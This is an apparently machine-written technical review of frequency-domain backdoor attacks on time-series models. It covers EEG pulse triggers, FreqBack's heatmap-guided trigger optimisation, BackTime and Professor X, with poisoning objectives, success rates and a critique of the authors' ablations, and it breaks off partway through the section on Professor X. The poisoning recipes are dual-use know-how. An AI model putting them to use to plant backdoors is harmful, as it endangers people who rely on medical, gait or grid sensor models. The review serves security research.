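# Frequency-domain triggers in backdoor attacks on time-series models

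## Backdoors and the frequency content of sensor signals

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a machine-learning model's training so that the finished model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose in advance when an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers, with triggers as simple as a small checkerboard stamped on the picture. Time-series models take in sequences of measurements, such as heart traces, traffic counts or the motion-sensor readings a watch uses to recognise its wearer's gait. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, attacked gait-recognition systems that use motion sensors. An attacker can alter a sequence of measurements at chosen moments or at chosen frequencies. A spectral trigger is one that the attacker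 defines or optimises as a change to chosen frequencies.

### Planting and activating a backdoor

In the usual procedure the attacker takes a small share of the training samples, adds the trigger to them and gives them all the same target label. Training then proceeds much as it would have anyway. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BadTime*, write the objective as a sum of two terms:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y_t)\in D_p}\,\ell(f_\theta(x'),y_t)$$

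Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, $D_c$ is the set of clean samples, and $D_p$ is the set of poisoned samples, which are labeled with the target class $y_t$. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean data, and the second trains it to predict $y_t$ when the trigger is present. A stealthier variant, the clean-label attack, adds the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

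In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in models that classify electroencephalograms (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In one of their datasets, eight people watched images flash on a laptop, and the classifier predicted from one second of EEG whether the flashed image was the target. The trigger was a 0.02-second pulse repeated every 0.2 seconds. The team added the pulse to trials from one person, labelled them all "target" and mixed about 580 of them with about 5,800 clean trials from other people. They trained EEGNet, a compact neural network for EEG, on the mixture and tested it on data from a person who was not in the training set.

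With a pulse amplitude of only 0.5% of the channels' average standard deviation, the poisoned network classified 66.4% of clean trials correctly and assigned 97.57% of triggered non-target trials to "target". The same network trained without poisoned data had a clean accuracy of 66.7% and assigned 0.65% of the triggered trials to "target". Poisoning therefore barely changed accuracy on clean data, and the pulse had almost no effect on the unpoisoned network. The attack still needs a large enough pulse. At 0.1%, the poisoned network assigned only 5.76% of triggered trials to "target", and its accuracy on clean trials fell to 56.3%, probably because trials with a barely visible pulse and a false label amount to mislabelled data.

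An attacker in the field would rarely know when a trial starts, so Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with pulses that started at random points in their period. The attack still succeeded far more often than the baseline.

These experiments report the two standard measures. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Both need a reference point. The 66.4% clean accuracy above is low in itself but close to the unpoisoned network's 66.7%. ASR depends on which inputs the experimenters count. If half of the test samples already belong to the target class, an accurate model will assign about half of all samples to the target label even if the trigger has no effect. Meng and colleagues avoid this by testing only on trials whose true class is not the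 target.

A third number, the poisoning rate, is the share of training samples that carry the trigger. The EEG experiment used ten poisoned trials per hundred clean ones, which is fairly high. On the same dataset, one per hundred still gave an average ASR of 80%.

### Supplying data and controlling training

In the EEG experiment the attacker only handed over data. Other attackers train the model themselves and deliver it finished. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, ran the same attack under both conditions, which makes their results a rare direct measure of what control over training is worth. (They also list a further possibility, editing the parameters of a finished model, and leave it aside.)

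The attack trains a generator network alongside the classifier to produce a separate trigger for each input, with an amplitude of at most 10% of the signal's range. It trains the two networks in alternation so that each adapts to the other. An attacker who controls training releases the resulting classifier, while one who can only supply data uses the generator to poison 10% of a training set, and the victim then trains a new classifier on that set.

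| Heartbeat dataset ECG5000, temporal convolutional network | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 94.6% | – |
| Attacker controls training | 92.7% | 100.0% |
| Attacker supplies data only | 89.5% | 89.0% |

Over all 13 datasets and three model types, the data-only attack averaged an ASR of 81.6%, while the attacker who controlled training reached 100% in 19 of 39 experiments and averaged 98.2% in the others. The data-only attack also reduced clean accuracy more, by about 5 percentage points compared with a little over 2. Jiang and colleagues found this surprising. They suspect it happens because the data-only attacker has no influence on training and because the victim's training set lacks the clean originals of the poisoned samples.

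A success rate measured with an attacker who controls training doesn't predict how well an attacker who only contributes recordings would do. This matters for the two main spectral attacks on time-series classifiers, because their inventors assume different attackers. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the attacker complete control of training. In *Professor X*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) assume a malicious data provider who mounts a clean-label attack.

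To activate a backdoor, the attacker must get the trigger into the deployed model's input. Xiang and colleagues name three routes: tampering with a few sensors or smart meters, spoofing their readings in transit, and compromising a data feed upstream. How much of the input the attacker must reach depends on the trigger's shape, which for spectral triggers follows from the Fourier transform.

### Amplitude, phase and energy

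Suppose a sensor delivers $N$ samples $x[0],\dots,x[N-1]$ at a rate of $f_s$ samples per second. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites them as a sum of sinusoids. In a common normalisation, the transform and its inverse are

$$X[k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\,e^{-i2\pi kn/N},\qquad x[n]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}X[k]\,e^{\,i2\pi kn/N}.$$

For $k$ up to $N/2$, the complex number $X[k]$ describes the sinusoid at $k f_s/N$ hertz. Its modulus $|X[k]|$ is the amplitude, which measures the sinusoid's strength, and its angle is the phase, which sets the sinusoid's shift in time. $X[0]$ is the sum of the samples. Some authors put the factor $1/N$ elsewhere, so amplitudes from two papers may need rescaling before comparison.

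Sensor readings are real numbers, so $X[N-k]$ is the complex conjugate of $X[k]$. An attacker who changes $X[k]$ must also make the conjugate change to $X[N-k]$, or the inverse transform will no longer give a real signal.

A waveform's shape depends on the phases of its frequency components as well as their amplitudes. A single sharp pulse and a stretch of noise can have the same amplitude spectrum and differ only in phase.

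Parseval's theorem links the two descriptions:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}|x[n]|^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}|X[k]|^2.$$

The energy of a signal is the same whether one adds it up over time or over frequency. The squared amplitudes of its frequency components, plotted against frequency, form the periodogram. This is the simplest estimate of how much power a signal has at each frequency.

Now let an attacker add a complex number $D$ to the coefficient at $k_0$, somewhere between 0 and $N/2$, and its conjugate to the coefficient at $N-k_0$. The inverse transform turns this into a change in the waveform of

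$$d[n]=\frac{2|D|}{N}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k_0 n}{N}+\arg D\right).$$

A change at a single frequency is a sinusoid that spans the whole window, so the attacker must be able to influence the sensor throughout. If the attacker instead adds a one-sample pulse of height $h$ at $n_0$, the DFT of the change is $h\,e^{-i2\pi kn_0/N}$. This has amplitude $h$ at every frequency, and the pulse's position affects only the phase.

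In one second of EEG sampled at 128 Hz ($N=128$), a sinusoid of amplitude $a$ has energy $Na^2/2=64a^2$, so a one-sample pulse of equal energy is $8a$ high. In the periodogram, the sinusoid is higher because all its energy is in two coefficients, while the pulse's energy is spread evenly over all 128. Each of the sinusoid's two peaks is 64 times as high as the pulse's flat spectrum. Whether a person or a detector would notice either one still depends on how much energy the clean signal has at the same samples or frequencies.

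Most triggers fall between these extremes. A pulse several samples long has most of its energy in a band of low frequencies, which narrows as the pulse gets longer. A repeating pulse has its energy at multiples of its repetition rate, which is 5 hertz for the 0.2-second period in the EEG experiment.

Jiang and colleagues compared a short trigger with a long one, though they did not set out to isolate the role of frequency. On ECG5000, with the same type of network as in the table, a fixed block of extreme values over the first 5% of the time steps reached an ASR of 56.1%, while imitation powerline noise over the whole signal reached 76.2%. They conclude that an effective trigger should produce smooth transitions across the entire signal. Because the two triggers also differed in height and shape, it is unclear how much of the gain came from length alone.

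### Filters, resampling and aliasing

Between the sensor and the model there is usually some signal processing. A linear filter multiplies each frequency component by a gain $H[k]$, so that, apart from effects at the edges of the window,

$$Y[k]=H[k]\,X[k].$$

A low-pass filter has a gain near one below some cutoff frequency and near zero above it. A band-pass filter keeps the frequencies between two cutoffs. A band-stop filter removes the frequencies between two cutoffs, and engineers often use a narrow one to remove mains hum. In practice, the gain changes gradually between one and zero over a range of frequencies, and the filter may also shift phases.

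Because filtering is linear, adding a trigger $P[k]$ to a signal $X[k]$ gives the output $H[k]X[k]+H[k]P[k]$. The trigger's contribution, $H[k]P[k]$, depends on its spectrum and the filter, but not on the signal it is added to.

Resampling converts a recording from one sampling rate to another. Half the sampling rate, $f_s/2$, is the Nyquist frequency, the highest that the samples can represent. The reason is a simple identity: for every whole number $n$,

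$$\cos\!\left(2\pi\frac{f}{f_s}n\right)=\cos\!\left(2\pi\frac{f_s-f}{f_s}n\right).$$

At a sampling rate $f_s$, a component at a frequency $f$ between $f_s/2$ and $f_s$ yields the same samples as one at $f_s-f$. More generally, aliasing makes a component above the Nyquist frequency, $f_s/2$, reappear at $|f-mf_s|$, where $m$ is the whole number nearest to $f/f_s$. To prevent this, careful down-sampling applies a low-pass filter before discarding samples, which removes components above the new Nyquist frequency. Without that filter, they fold down to lower frequencies and stay in the data. Ideal up-sampling keeps every component at its original frequency in hertz and adds no new ones.

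DFT index $k$ corresponds to a frequency of $kf_s/N$ hertz, where $f_s$ is the sampling rate and $N$ is the window length. If an attacker specifies a trigger by index and the victim uses a different sampling rate or window length, the same indices may represent different frequencies.

All of this processing is ordinary. Meng and colleagues down-sampled the recordings in the example above from 2,048 to 128 samples per second and applied a band-pass filter from 1 to 40 hertz before training. Liu and colleagues list band-stop filtering and down-sampling as common steps that a practical EEG backdoor has to withstand.

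### Three uses of "frequency-domain"

Researchers use "frequency-domain" to describe backdoor attacks in at least three different senses, and results about one do not apply to the others. Having a spectrum is not enough to make an attack "frequency-domain", because every trigger has one.

In the simplest sense, a frequency-domain trigger is one the attacker defines by its spectrum. Liu and colleagues' Professor X attack, for example, blends amplitudes from a real EEG recording into other recordings at selected electrodes and frequencies.

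"Frequency-domain" can also describe how the attacker searches for the trigger. FreqBack (Huang and colleagues) optimises the trigger's DFT coefficients using a frequency heatmap, which measures how much a small sinusoid at each frequency raises the model's loss. The two senses can overlap, since the Professor X attack also learns which frequencies to use.

The loosest sense of "frequency-domain trigger" covers any attack that uses Fourier features at some stage. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest case, an attack on models that forecast several related series at once. The attack computes the DFT of each target variable over the whole dataset and keeps only the lowest frequencies, as a compact summary of trend and periodicity. A small neural network turns these summaries into feature vectors, and the similarity between the vectors gives a graph of which variables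 behave alike. A second network takes that graph and the most recent raw measurements and outputs the trigger as a short run of values in time, four steps long in the main experiments. The Fourier transform therefore helps group the variables but does not specify the trigger.

One part of BackTime affects the trigger's spectrum. Lin and colleagues add a loss that pushes the sum of the trigger's values towards zero, to make the trigger fluctuate as real data do. They say this loss ensures that the trigger's frequencies closely match those of normal data, but the sum is the coefficient $X[0]$, so the loss restrains only the trigger's average level and leaves its other frequencies free. For example, the sequences $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,1,-1)$ both sum to zero, but the first has all its energy at the lowest non-zero frequency of a four-sample window and the second has all its energy at the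 Nyquist frequency.

Success is also measured differently in forecasting, and the results cannot be compared with an ASR. Forecasting has no target label, so Lin and colleagues measure the average error between the model's forecast and a target pattern the attacker has chosen. A low error means a successful attack. On the traffic dataset PEMS03, this error averaged 17.52 for backdoored models and 35.62 for clean ones, although the clean models received inputs without triggers.

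Later papers treat FreqBack and BackTime as separate attacks. Xiang and colleagues list FreqBack among attacks on classification and BackTime among attacks on forecasting. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on defending forecasting models, tests both BackTime and a forecasting version of FreqBack. This version replaces BackTime's trigger generator with a single trainable trigger, optimised with FreqBack's frequency-guided objective.

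The trigger in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) is a spatial filter, not a frequency filter. It is a matrix that mixes the signals of different electrodes.

There are three views of what matters most for triggers that attackers define by their spectrum or optimise with spectral guidance. The first is that these triggers work best when the attacker fits them to the frequencies the model is sensitive to. The second is that they are hardest to detect when the attacker takes them from real signals. The third, more sceptical view is that their spectra make them easy to detect. Testing these views means checking whether such triggers go unnoticed when someone inspects the waveform, whether they survive filtering and resampling, and whether spectral analysis exposes them.

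## The case for fitting triggers to the model's sensitive frequencies

Huang and colleagues argue that earlier backdoor attacks on time-series classifiers performed poorly because their triggers disturbed frequencies to which the victim models hardly respond. An attacker should do much better by first measuring which frequencies a model is sensitive to and then building the trigger from those, as Huang and colleagues do in their attack, FreqBack.

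They first tested older kinds of trigger on five classifiers. A Static trigger replaces a segment of the recording with random noise. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of computing small input changes that alter a model's output, gives every sample its own trigger. TSBA, by Jiang and colleagues, uses a network to generate triggers. On UWave, a dataset of hand gestures recorded with an accelerometer, Static triggers had an average ASR of 44.8% and PGD triggers 62.0%. TSBA's ASR was below 50% on every dataset except one. Some of the attacks also reduced the models' accuracy on clean data. Static triggers, for example, lowered it by 18.1 percentage points on UWave.

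To find out why, Huang and colleagues measured how sensitive each model was to each frequency on RacketSports, a set of smartwatch recordings of racket strokes. Recurrent networks, which process a series step by step and carry a memory forward, were most sensitive to low frequencies. A convolutional network, which slides short filters along the series, and a network that uses self-attention were more sensitive to middle and high frequencies. The team then examined the spectra of the older triggers on BiRNN, one of the recurrent networks. Static and PGD triggers had most of their strength at middle frequencies, and TSBA triggers at middle and high ones, so none concentrated on the low frequencies to which BiRNN was sensitive. The team saw the same mismatch on other datasets and call it the "root cause" of the poor results.

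### The frequency heatmap

The measurement behind this argument is the frequency heatmap, which Huang and colleagues adapted from research on image classifiers. (*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) had already used a similar map to choose trigger frequencies for images.) For each frequency index $k$, the attacker adds a small sinusoid to every sample in a clean dataset $D$ and records the average rise in the model's loss:

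$$S_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\lambda u_k),y\big)-\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $u_k$ is a waveform whose DFT is nonzero only at $k$ and its mirror index $N-k$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the disturbance. If the sinusoid at index $k$ raises the average loss from 0.2 to 0.5, then $S_k=0.3$.

A window of eight samples is short enough to work out $u_2$ by hand. Set $X[2]=X[6]=1$ and every other coefficient to zero. The inverse DFT then gives

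$$u_2[n]=\tfrac18\left(e^{i\pi n/2}+e^{-i\pi n/2}\right)=0.25\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi n}{2}\right),$$

so the eight samples are $0.25\times(1,0,-1,0,1,0,-1,0)$. This is a cosine that completes two cycles in the window. Its energy is $4\times0.25^2=0.25$, and Parseval's theorem gives the same value from the two coefficients, $(1+1)/8$. The example uses the DFT convention introduced earlier, because the transform pair printed in the FreqBack paper has the same sign in both exponents and so cannot be an exact inverse pair.

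The same waveform shows why a frequency that strongly affects one model might not affect another. Any four consecutive samples of $u_2$ add up to zero, so a filter that averages four samples removes it completely. A filter that subtracts the sample from two steps earlier doubles its amplitude to 0.5. A trained network contains many filters and non-linear steps, so its sensitivities are harder to work out, and the heatmap shows them as measured by experiment.

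If a sensor has several channels, the attacker repeats the measurement for each channel. The number of model evaluations grows with the number of samples, the series length and the number of channels, but the evaluations can run in parallel. The published plots show low frequencies at both ends and high frequencies in the middle, because indices $k$ and $N-k$ describe the same sinusoid.

The heatmap measures only how much a sinusoid hurts the model's prediction of the correct label. An attacker wants to push the model towards a particular wrong label, and a frequency that greatly hurts the correct prediction may not be good for that.

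### Optimising the trigger and retraining the model

FreqBack searches for the DFT coefficients $P$ of a trigger for each sample $x$. The triggered sample is $\tilde{x}=x+\mathcal{F}^{-1}(P)$, where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse DFT, and the search minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\min_P\;\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\tilde{y}\big)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert S_m-P_m\rVert^2\;+\;\beta\Big(\lVert P\rVert^2+\lVert\mathcal{F}^{-1}(P)\rVert^2\Big)$$

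The first term is small when the model assigns the triggered sample to the attacker's label $\tilde{y}$. The second pulls the trigger's coefficients towards the heatmap on each of the $M$ channels. The third keeps the trigger small. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

Huang and colleagues describe the third term as a limit in both the time and the frequency domain. By Parseval's theorem, however, its two quantities are the same energy up to a constant factor, so the term is a single penalty on the trigger's total energy. It sets no hard limit on how far the trigger may move any one reading.

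Leaving out the first term shows what the heatmap term does. For one channel, with the earlier DFT convention, the other two terms are smallest at

$$P=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta(1+1/N)}\,S.$$

This is a scaled-down copy of the heatmap. It is the same for every sample and target label, since $S$ depends on neither. The heatmap can therefore help in choosing frequencies, but only the first term can move a given sample towards a given label.

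The attack alternates between optimising triggers and fine-tuning the model. Starting from a trained classifier, the attacker estimates the heatmap, optimises triggers for the samples to be poisoned, and fine-tunes the classifier on both clean and poisoned samples. The next round computes new triggers against the fine-tuned classifier, so the triggers adapt to the model while the model learns to respond to them. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues poisoned half of the training data and ran three rounds. This poisoning rate is very high compared with the 10% used for TSBA, but that matters less for an attacker who controls training and can hide the poisoned data.

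When the model is in use, the attacker runs the optimiser again for each input they want to attack. FreqBack has no fixed pattern that they could prepare in advance and add to any recording.

### Results on eight datasets

The main experiments covered five architectures: two recurrent networks (BiRNN and LSTM), two convolutional ones (CNN and TCN), and DynamicConv, which combines convolution with self-attention. The eight datasets ranged from simulated web traffic and stock prices to accelerometer and EEG recordings. Each poisoned sample had a randomly chosen wrong label as its target in the random-label setting, while all poisoned samples shared one target in the single-label setting. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models in the random-label setting.

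| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, FreqBack | ASR, Static | ASR, PGD | ASR, TSBA | ASR, FreqBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 83.8 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 90.9 | 41.8 | 95.5 |
| Climate | 93.3 | 94.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 46.3 | 96.3 |
| Stock | 39.8 | 36.5 | 56.3 | 88.8 | 34.5 | 98.2 |
| ElectricDevices | 68.7 | 66.9 | 86.4 | 74.2 | 14.4 | 98.6 |
| Epilepsy | 94.9 | 93.5 | 63.3 | 79.6 | 22.9 | 94.2 |
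| RacketSports | 84.6 | 81.6 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 20.7 | 93.1 |
| UWave | 78.6 | 79.5 | 44.8 | 62.0 | 11.8 | 91.1 |
| Eye | 96.0 | 94.5 | 85.0 | 98.8 | 78.5 | 99.0 |

FreqBack had the highest average ASR on every dataset, from 91.1% to 99.0%. Its lead over PGD ranged from 0.2 points on Eye to 29.1 on UWave. It did not lead in every individual test, however. On Epilepsy with the CNN, for example, the simple noise segment reached 100% and FreqBack reached 83.6%.

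Clean accuracy changed little on most datasets and rose slightly on Climate and UWave. The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than 3%, which is true on average but not on every dataset. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on Stock, where all the models already performed poorly, and by 3.0 on RacketSports.

The comparison with TSBA needs care because Jiang and colleagues designed the attack for a single target label. Its generator receives no information about which label the attacker wants for a particular sample, so random labels make its task close to impossible, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In the single-label setting, ASR averaged 95.6% for TSBA and 99.3% for FreqBack over the eight datasets. The two attacks differed more in clean accuracy, which fell by about 5.6 points with TSBA and by about 0.5 with FreqBack.

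A closer competitor is TimeTrojan, from *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022), which shares three authors with the FreqBack paper. TimeTrojan optimises its trigger for several objectives at once and uses no heatmap. The 2022 paper reports an ASR of 100% in most tests on six classifiers and six datasets. Huang and colleagues compared FreqBack with a version of TimeTrojan that searches for triggers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a pool of candidates and keeps the best. They used only three small datasets because of the computation required.

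On Epilepsy, TimeTrojan had an average ASR of 89.5%, compared with 94.2% for FreqBack. On RacketSports, TimeTrojan's ASR was higher, at 95.7% to 93.1%, but its clean accuracy was 5.5 points lower. Its ASR was also slightly higher on Climate, again with lower clean accuracy.

The two attacks differ far more in speed. TimeTrojan took 7,690.8 seconds, or more than two hours, to produce triggers for the 242 training samples of RacketSports with BiRNN as the victim model. TSBA took 19.4 seconds and FreqBack took 3.5, including 0.2 for the heatmap. Huang and colleagues report that FreqBack was about 3,000 times faster than TimeTrojan overall. Some of that speed-up comes from running samples in parallel, since their TimeTrojan runs had to process samples one at a time.

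### Taking the heatmap away

These results show that FreqBack works well in its authors' tests, but not that it works because its triggers match the heatmap. The best evidence for that explanation is an ablation, in which Huang and colleagues changed the heatmap term and left the rest of the attack in place. They tried optimisation with no frequency guidance, with changes to low frequencies only, and with changes to high frequencies only. The table gives the ASR without guidance, in per cent, and the difference in percentage points for each alternative, again averaged over five models.

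| Dataset | ASR without guidance | Heatmap | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 94.5 | +1.0 | +0.4 | −4.0 |
| Climate | 95.0 | +1.3 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Stock | 100.0 | −1.8 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Epilepsy | 94.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −2.9 |
| RacketSports | 93.8 | −0.7 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| UWave | 88.2 | +2.9 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| Eye | 97.0 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mean | 94.7 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |

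Heatmap guidance raised the average attack success rate from 94.7% to 95.3%, but lowered the rate on three of the seven datasets. It gave the best success rate on only three datasets, although Huang and colleagues write that most of the best rates came with heatmap guidance. It also raised clean accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points on average, roughly twice as much as either band-limited alternative.

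Differences this small may be noise. The percentages reported for RacketSports are all consistent with a test set of 61 samples, so a difference of 0.7 points across five models would be about two classifications out of 305. The gain on UWave is larger and could be real, but the ablation includes no repeated runs to check it against.

The high-frequency triggers are a more direct problem for the "root cause" claim. On RacketSports, where the heatmaps showed recurrent networks reacting mainly to low frequencies, these triggers reached an average ASR of 94.8% across the five models, a combined 26 points short of perfect scores. Even if the two recurrent networks accounted for the whole shortfall, the triggers would still have worked on them about 87% of the time on average.

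Huang and colleagues' original example of mismatch, BiRNN on RacketSports, has a similar weakness, because PGD triggers still had an ASR of 93.4% there and Static triggers 85.3%. PGD did much worse on RacketSports with LSTM and CNN, at 55.7% and 49.2%. FreqBack's own triggers have spectra resembling the heatmap, but this doesn't support the case either, because the second term of the objective forces the resemblance.

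The claim could still hold, because FreqBack penalises large triggers without forbidding them, so the optimiser can compensate for a poor choice of frequency by making the trigger stronger. A mismatch would then increase the trigger's size and leave the ASR almost unchanged. The ablation would not reveal this, since it reports only accuracy and ASR. A fair test would give all the alternatives the same energy, or compare the smallest trigger with which each one reaches, say, 90% ASR.

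FreqBack probably succeeds without its heatmap because the first term of the objective already contains the useful information. To reduce the loss for the target label, the optimiser computes the gradient with respect to each DFT coefficient, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change at that frequency. This measure of frequency sensitivity suits the task better than the heatmap because it is specific to the sample and the target label and takes account of phase.

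Searching in the frequency domain also adds nothing by itself. The DFT is linear and, with suitable scaling, preserves lengths, so a plain gradient descent step in the coefficients changes the waveform exactly as a step taken directly in time would. An optimiser that adapts its step size to each coefficient could behave differently, but the advantage would then come from the optimiser. Standard PGD, by contrast, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every reading by the same amount in each step, regardless of the model's sensitivity to it. This, rather than the heatmaps, could explain part of FreqBack's lead over PGD.

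Alternating between optimising the triggers and training the model probably matters too. Jiang and colleagues observed that time-series models struggle to learn simple triggers because the clean signal tends to overwhelm them, so they trained the generator and classifier together. FreqBack also alternates between the two, but its ablation varies only the frequency guidance, so it is unknown how much of the ASR comes from retraining the model and how much from optimising each trigger.

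Huang and colleagues also infer that the heatmap leads to features that models learn easily and that carry over to new data. On Epilepsy, the ASR of PGD triggers fell from 98.3% on the training set to 79.6% on the test set, while FreqBack's fell only from 97.4% to 94.2%. The pattern was the same on RacketSports. But FreqBack without the heatmap had an ASR of 94.5% on the Epilepsy test set, so the heatmap is not needed to prevent a large drop.

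The EEG experiment of Meng and colleagues also counts against the idea that a trigger must exploit a sensitivity the model already has. Their pulse had almost no effect on the unpoisoned network, so the poisoned training created nearly all of the sensitivity to it. Nobody measured the network's heatmap, so the pulses may have contained frequencies to which the network was already mildly sensitive. Still, a backdoor attacker can change what a model responds to, so existing sensitivities limit them less than they limit someone who must take the model as it is.

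### Backdoor or adversarial example?

A further objection is that FreqBack produces its triggers at test time in the same way that an attacker makes targeted adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually by optimisation against a finished model, to make the model misclassify it. Making one requires no tampering with training. FreqBack's attacker also takes a finished model and a test sample, and optimises a small change until the model gives the desired label.

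If the backdoor is real, these optimised changes must work much more often on the tampered model than on an ordinary one. Testing this would mean training a model on clean data, running the same optimiser on it with the same penalties, and counting how often it reaches the target label. If that happened 10% of the time, the retraining would account for most of FreqBack's success, whereas at 90% it would contribute little and FreqBack would be mainly an adversarial attack. Huang and colleagues do not report this test, and the "clean" results in their tables are accuracies on unaltered inputs. Meng and colleagues did run the corresponding control by testing their pulse on the unpoisoned network.

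Random target labels make the objection stronger. In an ordinary backdoor, the model learns to associate one pattern with one label, so an attacker only needs to know the pattern. With random labels, the same model must output different labels for different triggers, and the attacker finds each trigger by using the model's gradients to optimise for the desired label. The model may have learned to follow such changes more easily, but the information about which label to output comes from the optimiser.

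Other work shows that optimisation can steer untampered time-series models. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has a cleanly trained model but none of its training data. The attacker uses targeted PGD to push samples from an unrelated dataset towards each of the model's classes, then uses the altered samples in place of the missing training data. In the paper's example, a heartbeat classifier placed these samples in several distinct groups close to real training data. This is weaker evidence than the missing control would provide, because Dong and colleagues put no limit on the size of the changes and give no success rate for this step.

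Some evidence also supports FreqBack. PGD too optimises each trigger separately, yet it reached only 62.0% on UWave, so optimisation at test time does not guarantee success. But Huang and colleagues capped PGD's changes at 0.3 and limited FreqBack's only with the soft penalty. Judging by the scales of their spectral plots, the attacks used triggers of quite different sizes. For the CNN on Climate, FreqBack's changes extended to around 15 units and PGD's to around 4. For the LSTM on Eye, FreqBack's extended to around 1.5 and PGD's to around 0.2. Part of FreqBack's lead may therefore come from larger triggers.

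The relation was reversed for BiRNN on Epilepsy. FreqBack's changes were on the order of 0.001, hundreds of times smaller than PGD's, yet its ASR was 100%. An ordinary network is unlikely to change its decision for so small a disturbance, so if the plotted scale is right, the retraining probably did implant a backdoor in this case.

An attacker with a fixed trigger can add it to a sensor's readings without knowing what they are. FreqBack's optimiser needs the sample, the model's gradients and some computing time, which Huang and colleagues put at less than 0.1 seconds per sample. Computing time is a smaller difficulty than needing the whole sample. A change at a single frequency spans the whole window, so altering a live signal as it arrives would mean changing the first reading before the last one exists. The attack can still work on stored recordings, or where the attacker can hold back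 a full window before passing it on. For forecasting, *TimeGuard* requires triggers to use only information available up to the current moment.

### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated FreqBack's classification experiments. The closest work is the forecasting version in *TimeGuard*, but it uses a single trigger for all inputs, so its results can neither confirm nor refute the original classification results.

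Dong and colleagues provide an indirect check on the claim about architectures. Their triggers include fixed sinusoids that imitate power-line interference, with wavelengths of 5, 10 and 20 samples. They call these high, middle and low frequencies, although the highest is only 40% of the Nyquist frequency. Since nobody fitted these triggers to a model, differences in ASR between them should reflect how easily the models learn each frequency. The three frequencies had almost equal average ASRs across eight datasets and four models. The table below gives ASRs in per cent, and its rows for individual models are averages calculated from the published results.

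| Model | 5 samples (high) | 10 samples (middle) | 20 samples (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime (convolutional) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 |
| MACNN (convolutional with attention) | 87.2 | 84.0 | 75.4 |
| TCN (convolutional) | 67.7 | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| LSTMFCN (recurrent and convolutional) | 39.6 | 49.2 | 56.5 |
| All four | 67.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |

These results support Huang and colleagues only weakly, because the pattern depends heavily on single datasets. The attack worked best at the lowest frequency on LSTMFCN, the only model with a recurrent part. On the other models it worked best, or equally well, at the highest. But LSTMFCN's ASR on one small dataset, Coffee, went from 0% at the high frequency to 100% at the low one, and without Coffee the difference shrinks from about 17 points to 5. On MACNN, the advantage of high frequencies disappears without the Wine dataset.

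Some of the high success rates are also poor evidence that the triggers work. MACNN's clean accuracy on the TwoPatterns dataset fell from 100% to 25.9% with all three sinusoids, while its ASR was 100%. A model that gives nearly every input the target label would produce these figures with any trigger. These results are consistent with architecture having a modest effect on which frequencies work best, but they show no sign of the large effect that a "root cause" would imply.

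Later attacks have mostly targeted forecasting models. Xiang and colleagues, who study forecasting, cite FreqBack as an example of a model-specific trigger, as does *Mind the Intention* (2026), which studies attacks on power-grid forecasts. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also attacks forecasting models, with a method that concerns where in time the trigger sits relative to the forecast values it is meant to change.

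## The case for taking triggers from the spectra of real signals

FreqBack derives its triggers from the model under attack, while Professor X, an attack by Liu and colleagues, takes them from real EEG recordings. Liu and colleagues argue that patterns invented in the time domain can be detected because they inevitably add unnatural frequencies to an EEG, as the pulses of Meng and colleagues do. If the attacker instead copies the strength of certain frequencies from another real EEG, the altered spectrum should still look natural. Professor X is the main attempt to do this with time series, and it appears to exist only as a preprint.

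Triggers built in the time domain can also look natural. Multiplying a recording by 0.8, for example, shrinks every amplitude by the same factor, so the spectrum keeps its shape. Liu and colleagues use this kind of change as one of their comparison attacks and call it stealthy for that reason. Manhattan, one of the attacks on forecasting models tested in *TimeGuard*, finds segments of the real series that resemble the target pattern and uses the window just before them as the trigger. Whether a trigger looks natural depends more on where it comes from than on the domain in which the attacker builds it.

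### Blending two amplitude spectra

In Professor X, the attacker first picks one real recording from each class to serve as that class's trigger. The attacker then runs a search to choose which electrodes and frequencies to alter, and blends the trigger's amplitudes at those electrodes and frequencies into other recordings.

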